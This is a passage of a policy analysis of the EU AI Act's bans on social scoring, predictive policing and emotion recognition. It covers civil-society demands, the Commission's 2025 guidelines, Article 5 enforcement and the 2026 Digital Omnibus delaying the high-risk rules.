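The final ban on social scoring applies to private companies, as Liberties had asked. The Council of the European Union first extended the ban to them in a compromise text of November 2021. It kept the extension in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the position that ministers took to the trilogue. The Parliament voted for the extension in June 2023, so both sides wanted it before the negotiations began.

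Liberties published its demand four months before the Council's first compromise, so it may have had some influence, but the timing alone does not show that it did. Others were also asking for a stricter Article 5. García Majado notes that the EU's data protection authorities recommended more bans in June 2021, before Liberties published its paper.

Campaigners can more plausibly claim credit for the other two bans, which came from the Parliament. The Parliament's two lead members used some of the same arguments against predictive policing as the coalition that Fair Trials had helped to organise. Liberties' contribution is harder to identify, because it joined the coalition's public demands only in July 2023, after the Parliament had voted.

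The negotiators also accepted the Parliament's deletion of "trustworthiness" from the social scoring ban, which the 2021 coalition had wanted, and dropped "for general purpose" from the recital. Both changes make it easier to challenge a benefits agency's fraud score, such as the French one that Liberties criticised. But recital 31 now protects lawful evaluations carried out "for a specific purpose", and the agency could argue that detecting payment errors is such a purpose. A challenger must also meet the conditions about worse treatment, which did not change.

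### The governments' reasons and the national security exemption

The Council explained its 2022 changes for police in general terms, citing the "particular specificities of law enforcement authorities", their need for flexibility in using high-risk systems, and the confidentiality of sensitive operational data. These are reasons for lighter duties on high-risk systems, but they do not explain why police should be free to use a particular prohibited one. The Council's text did not ban predictive policing at all. García Majado suggests a more practical motive for narrowing the ban on predictive policing, namely that several member states already used such tools.

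Governments said they excluded national security from the Act because the EU treaties make it the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 also cites the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that apply to it. Article 2(3) therefore exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company.

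An intelligence service could therefore use something like the postcode score to look for future terrorists without breaching the AI Act. If it lent the software to the police to look for burglars, the Act would apply, because recital 24 applies the rules to an exempt system once someone uses it for law enforcement or public security. But counter-terrorism can be both police work and national security, and the Act does not define the boundary between the two.

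The Council's 2022 text already excluded national security, reflecting the wishes of a number of member states, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Liberties and its partners nevertheless wrote in 2024 that negotiators had introduced the exemption in the last stages of the trilogue. The Parliament's text had excluded only military systems, but the Parliament accepted the national security exemption in the trilogue.

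### Liberties' verdict on the final Act

Liberties, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Civic Forum criticised the national security exemption in a joint analysis, *Packed with loopholes* (Day, Iwańska and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that the Act failed to protect the rule of law and civic space, and that its bans were likely to become "empty declarations". They called national security a "rights-free zone" and argued that EU law allows exceptions for it only case by case. They also asked how anyone outside government could check whether a claim of national security was genuine, which the Act does not specify.

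The Civil Liberties Union for Europe makes the predictive policing ban sound weaker than it is. It wrote that the ban applies only when the system is not supporting a police officer's assessment, but the exception covers only assessments already based on facts linked to a crime. A routine check of a computer's score would not qualify. The organisation is right that police, migration authorities and courts can still use emotion recognition, even though the EU itself acknowledged doubts about its scientific basis.

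Like Reich and Day in 2023, they did not mention the social scoring ban, although it was the only one of the three demands that Liberties had won in full.

Day and colleagues also warned that a provider can escape the high-risk rules by deciding that its system poses no significant risk, even if Annex III lists the system's use. This loophole is narrower for the practices discussed here because, under Article 6(3) of the Act as adopted, a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. That should include most software that scores individuals for the police, and probably most emotion recognition.

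A stronger objection is that the rules allow secrecy. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems only in a non-public part of the EU database and do not have to publish summaries of their impact assessments. Someone whom police stopped because of a risk list may therefore be unable to find out that the list exists or argue that Article 5 bans it. Day and colleagues noted that such a system can still be illegal under data protection and anti-discrimination law, but enforcing those laws usually means going to court over each system.

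## The guidelines and the bans in practice, 2025 and 2026

The 2024 Act left many terms in its bans undefined and required the Commission to publish guidelines on applying the bans. In a January 2025 paper connected with the Commission's consultation, Liberties set out how it wanted the definition of an AI system and five of the eight bans to be interpreted. The five included the bans on social scoring and predictive policing, but not the one on emotion recognition. Liberties said it had chosen bans that particularly concerned it and that might have had less public attention than others, such as the ban on remote biometric identification.

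Liberties thought the social scoring ban could cover many systems but was so vague that companies would lobby to narrow it. It called the predictive policing ban "extremely weak". It also described predictive policing itself as "remarkably unsuccessful", citing only The Markup's investigation of one American company's software.

The paper repeatedly calls the Commission's forthcoming text "delegated acts", though it sometimes uses the correct word, "guidelines". A delegated act is binding legislation that the Commission adopts under a power the legislature has given it, and the Act gives it no such power over Article 5. Guidelines only set out how the Commission interprets the bans, and the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans differently.

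The confusion matters because Liberties asked for some things that the Commission cannot impose through guidelines. For example, it wanted a judge or similar authority to check the facts behind a police prediction, which the Commission could have recommended but not required. But campaigners who dislike one of the Commission's readings can ask a court to reject it.

### How the Commission answered

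The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. Liberties had asked for interpretations that covered as many systems as possible. The Commission instead started from the principle that the bans should be narrow because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, but it often interpreted particular terms more broadly than that principle suggests.

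| Liberties' request | The Commission's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring: "over a certain period of time" should not be decisive | The data must span some period, but authorities should watch for attempts to get round this | Partly met |
| Social scoring: read "social behaviour" broadly | The term covers private, social and business life, including paying debts and obeying traffic rules | Met |
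| Social scoring: count proxy data such as postcodes | Personal characteristics include address, income and household members, but there is no general rule on proxies | Largely met |
| Predictive policing: clarify "solely" | It applies both to profiling and to assessing personality traits; any other factor must be "real, substantial and meaningful" | Met, but with the narrower reading |
| Predictive policing: read "criminal offence" broadly | The term has its own meaning in EU law, which national labels do not settle; administrative offences remain outside | Largely met |
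| Predictive policing: require independent verification of the "objective and verifiable" facts | No such requirement | Refused |
| Predictive policing: be as inclusive as possible, since the ban omits places, groups and events | Crime maps are outside the ban; applying a group profile to an individual can fall within it | Mostly refused |

Liberties wanted the ban on social scoring to apply whether an agency used a system for a day or a year. The Commission applied the ban's time period to the data a system analyses rather than to how long the system is used. Using software for one day could therefore count as social scoring if it analyses years of records, but a one-off rating based on a single situation probably would not.

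The European Commission's answer on "solely" helps the police, because if the word had applied only to profiling, a prediction that drew on someone's personality traits might have been illegal whatever other evidence supported it. But the Commission also made the ban harder to evade. A force that added an old complaint that led nowhere to a score based on age and postcode would probably still break the ban, because such a complaint is hardly a substantial factor.

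The Commission's refusal to require independent verification is more serious. The Commission expects trained staff, who can be police officers, to assess the facts. One of its examples of a permitted system even seems to stretch the exception. Software picks out someone in a crowd who appears to be preparing a crime, and a human then reviews the result. Under Article 5, the human assessment must "already" rest on facts linked to a crime, but here the software flags the person before a human reviews anything. The Commission could reply that the software analyses what the person is doing, so the prediction does not depend solely on a profile.

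The European Commission confirmed the plain reading of the Act, that the ban does not cover software that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime to help police decide where to patrol. If the software then uses an area's score to judge whether a particular resident will offend, the Commission treats this as a prediction about a person. It is still unclear whether the ban covers a map built partly from the home addresses of convicted burglars.

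The examples also bear on whether police may rank convicted people by their chance of reoffending. The Commission allows software that helps officials decide on a prisoner's early release, and a tool that helps a judge decide whether to detain someone before trial, even if it takes account of age group, income and employment. These examples favour the police, but they concern decisions about one person in an existing case, and ranking everyone who has ever had a burglary conviction goes further. The Commission thought it likely that a police tool would be illegal if it rated children partly by the risk scores of their siblings, friends or parents.

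### Emotion recognition

Liberties made no requests about emotion recognition in this paper, but the European Commission interpreted the ban on it broadly. Under its interpretation, "workplace" includes recruitment, volunteering and self-employment, and biometric data include the way someone types. A university may not use a camera to infer whether students are paying attention.

The Commission also read the exceptions narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to prevent theft. Monitoring staff for stress, burnout or depression remains illegal, but an employer may measure the stress of someone operating dangerous machinery. An employer could argue that spotting angry workers before a fight protects health, but would have to show that the system was strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would work.

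Article 5 mentions only emotions, but the Commission interpreted the ban as covering intentions too. This probably makes it illegal to use a facial lie detector on job applicants, even if its maker says it detects deception, not emotion. Customers get little protection. A call centre may track its callers' anger, though not its employees'.

### Three welfare systems

In its 2025 paper, Liberties used three welfare systems to show why the social scoring ban needed to be read broadly. The Commission's answers help people who want to challenge such systems. The Commission regards selection for an extra inspection as unfavourable treatment, even if the person loses no money. The ban can apply even when a human takes the final decision, if the score plays a sufficiently important part in it. If a supervisor investigates, the agency must show that its data are relevant and its treatment of people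 is justified.

But the European Commission accepts that agencies have a legitimate reason to look for fraud using relevant data that they collected lawfully. Whether a system is banned therefore depends heavily on the data it uses. An agency can probably compare a claimant's declared income with tax records, but it cannot estimate the risk of fraud from a spouse's ethnic origin, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work.

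According to Liberties, a French civil society organisation obtained the source code of the algorithm used by France's family allowance fund and confirmed that it discriminated, but the fund was still using it in January 2025. Liberties says the system clearly qualifies as social scoring, but this is hard to check because Liberties did not list the data the algorithm scores. The Commission's example of illegal scoring by a household allowance agency looks similar. The example's footnote ends with a stray "Familiales (CNAF)", the end of the fund's name and its initials, so the Commission apparently had the fund in mind, but it did not say that the fund's system was illegal. If the algorithm uses only data relevant to entitlement, the fund has a reasonable defence, though it would still have to justify how it treats people with high scores.

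The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possibly fraudulent. Liberties reported that the algorithm's design included racial profiling, and that its use of postcodes disadvantaged people who tended to be poorer or from a migrant background. Article 5 would very probably prohibit such a system today. The European Commission described a tax authority that scores families on low income, dual nationality and social behaviour, then stops their benefits and demands repayment, and it cited the Dutch scandal as a similar case. The Commission considered this practice illegal on both of the ban's grounds, because the data came from unrelated contexts and the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate. Article 5 does not help the victims of the Dutch scandal, which happened years before the ban. In 2020 a Dutch court also ruled against SyRI, a separate government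 system for detecting fraud.

**Denmark.** The authorities' fraud detection system factored in "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns and family arrangements. Liberties, relying on a November 2024 report by Amnesty International, objected that nobody had defined these terms, which left room for arbitrary decisions. This is the least certain of the three cases, because who lives with whom can affect a person's entitlement to benefits, so the data may come from a related context. A better argument would be that an unusual household does not justify an investigation. Denmark's partial exemption from the AI Act would not protect the system, because the exemption concerns police and criminal justice work.

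A challenger would also have to show that the system counts as AI. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Liberties wanted any level of inference and any degree of autonomy to be enough. The definition could decide some welfare cases, since an agency can score claimants with fairly simple statistics or rules that officials wrote by hand.

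### Police tools still in use

The ban has not ended predictive policing in Europe. In 2025 Statewatch and partner organisations documented data-driven systems in police forces and prisons in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. The European Commission mentioned three crime prediction systems in its guidelines: the Dutch police's Criminality Awareness System, Precobs in Germany and Switzerland, and OxRec, a Dutch probation tool that estimates the risk of violent reoffending. It did not say whether Article 5 bans any of them.

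The Criminality Awareness System and Precobs forecast where crime will occur, so they probably fall outside the ban. OxRec scores individuals, but only prisoners and people on probation, and it resembles the reoffending tools that the Commission allows as support for human decisions.

Companies can also make some predictions about their customers. The Commission applies the ban to companies that work for the police or have a legal duty to look for crime, as banks do with money laundering. It does not apply the ban to a business that profiles customers to protect its own interests, if any prediction about crime is only incidental. It is less clear whether the ban covers a shop that specifically predicts which customers will steal.

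### Enforcement and review

The bans apply to old systems as well as new ones, but the rules on supervision and fines took effect only on 2 August 2025, six months after the bans. During those six months, people could ask a national court to stop a banned practice, because the bans have direct effect. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that the guidelines became available in all the EU's official languages on 29 July 2025.

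Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can now complain to the national supervisor. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. But the European Commission explains that each member state decides whether and how far to fine its own public bodies. That weakens the deterrent for police forces and welfare agencies, which run most of the systems that Liberties has criticised.

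By early December 2026, there seemed to be no widely reported fine or court ruling under Article 5 concerning any of the three practices. The headline of an October Euronews article, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), suggests that the first prominent enforcement case concerned AI laboratories instead. Violations of the bans could still be going unchallenged, since people may not know that a police risk list exists.

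Article 112 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of bans needs to change, and to report to the Parliament and the Council. The Commission has to propose a new law to add a ban. It can revise or withdraw its guidelines much more easily, and has promised to review them when experience or a court ruling makes this necessary.

### The Digital Omnibus

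*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to simplify its application. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation added two bans, bringing the total to ten, according to the online legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

One new ban covers "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that both took effect on 2 December 2026 and carry the same maximum fine as the older bans. The omnibus shows that the EU can extend Article 5 quickly when its institutions agree, but the new bans do not cover crime maps or emotion recognition by police, two of the main gaps campaigners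 had identified.

The omnibus also postponed the rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It entered into force six days before those rules would have started. The delay affects the systems discussed here in different ways:

- **Lie detectors used by police and border authorities** remain legal, and their providers do not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight.
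- **Police software that assesses individuals** must still stay within the limits of Article 5, but the additional high-risk duties do not yet apply.
- **Emotion recognition in shops** is subject for now mainly to the duty to inform customers, which did not move with the high-risk rules. This is close to what the Commission proposed in 2021.
- **Ordinary crime maps** are unaffected, since they are probably not high-risk.

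Existing systems may be exempt from the requirements for longer. Under Article 111 of the 2024 text, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the cut-off moved with the start date, a company that sells a shop an emotion recognition system in mid-2027 might never have to make that version comply. Police forces already had until 2030 for many of their existing tools, so the delay matters more for tools they buy before December 2027.

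The delay also weakens part of the European Commission's reasoning about the bans. The Commission relied on the high-risk rules to ensure that competent staff check police predictions against facts, and suggested that the same rules would help welfare agencies avoid illegal scoring. The AI Act does not make those safeguards compulsory until December 2027. Article 5 still requires a human assessment based on facts if police want to use its exception, but the detailed duties that would make a careless assessment easier to detect will not apply until then.

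Liberties opposed the omnibus. Naranjo and Day (2026) argued in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights* that the delay would leave people exposed to errors, bias and discrimination for longer. They welcomed one concession. Providers who decide that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk must still register that decision, a duty the Commission had proposed to abolish. After the Parliament's vote in June, Naranjo (2026) complained in *The AI Omnibus* that the EU had rushed the law through without an impact assessment or meaningful consultation.

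Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the omnibus from the opposite position, that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo regards the changes as mostly cosmetic because they postpone the burden without removing it. The two criticisms are compatible, since a delay can leave people without protection for 16 months and companies still facing the same rules afterwards.

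Neither of Liberties' two articles mentions Article 5, which contains the bans. Liberties was right that the omnibus delayed important protections, but the original bans on predictive policing, social scoring and emotion recognition stayed in force. Its argument about the high-risk rules applies most strongly to systems that those bans do not cover, such as a lie detector at a border.
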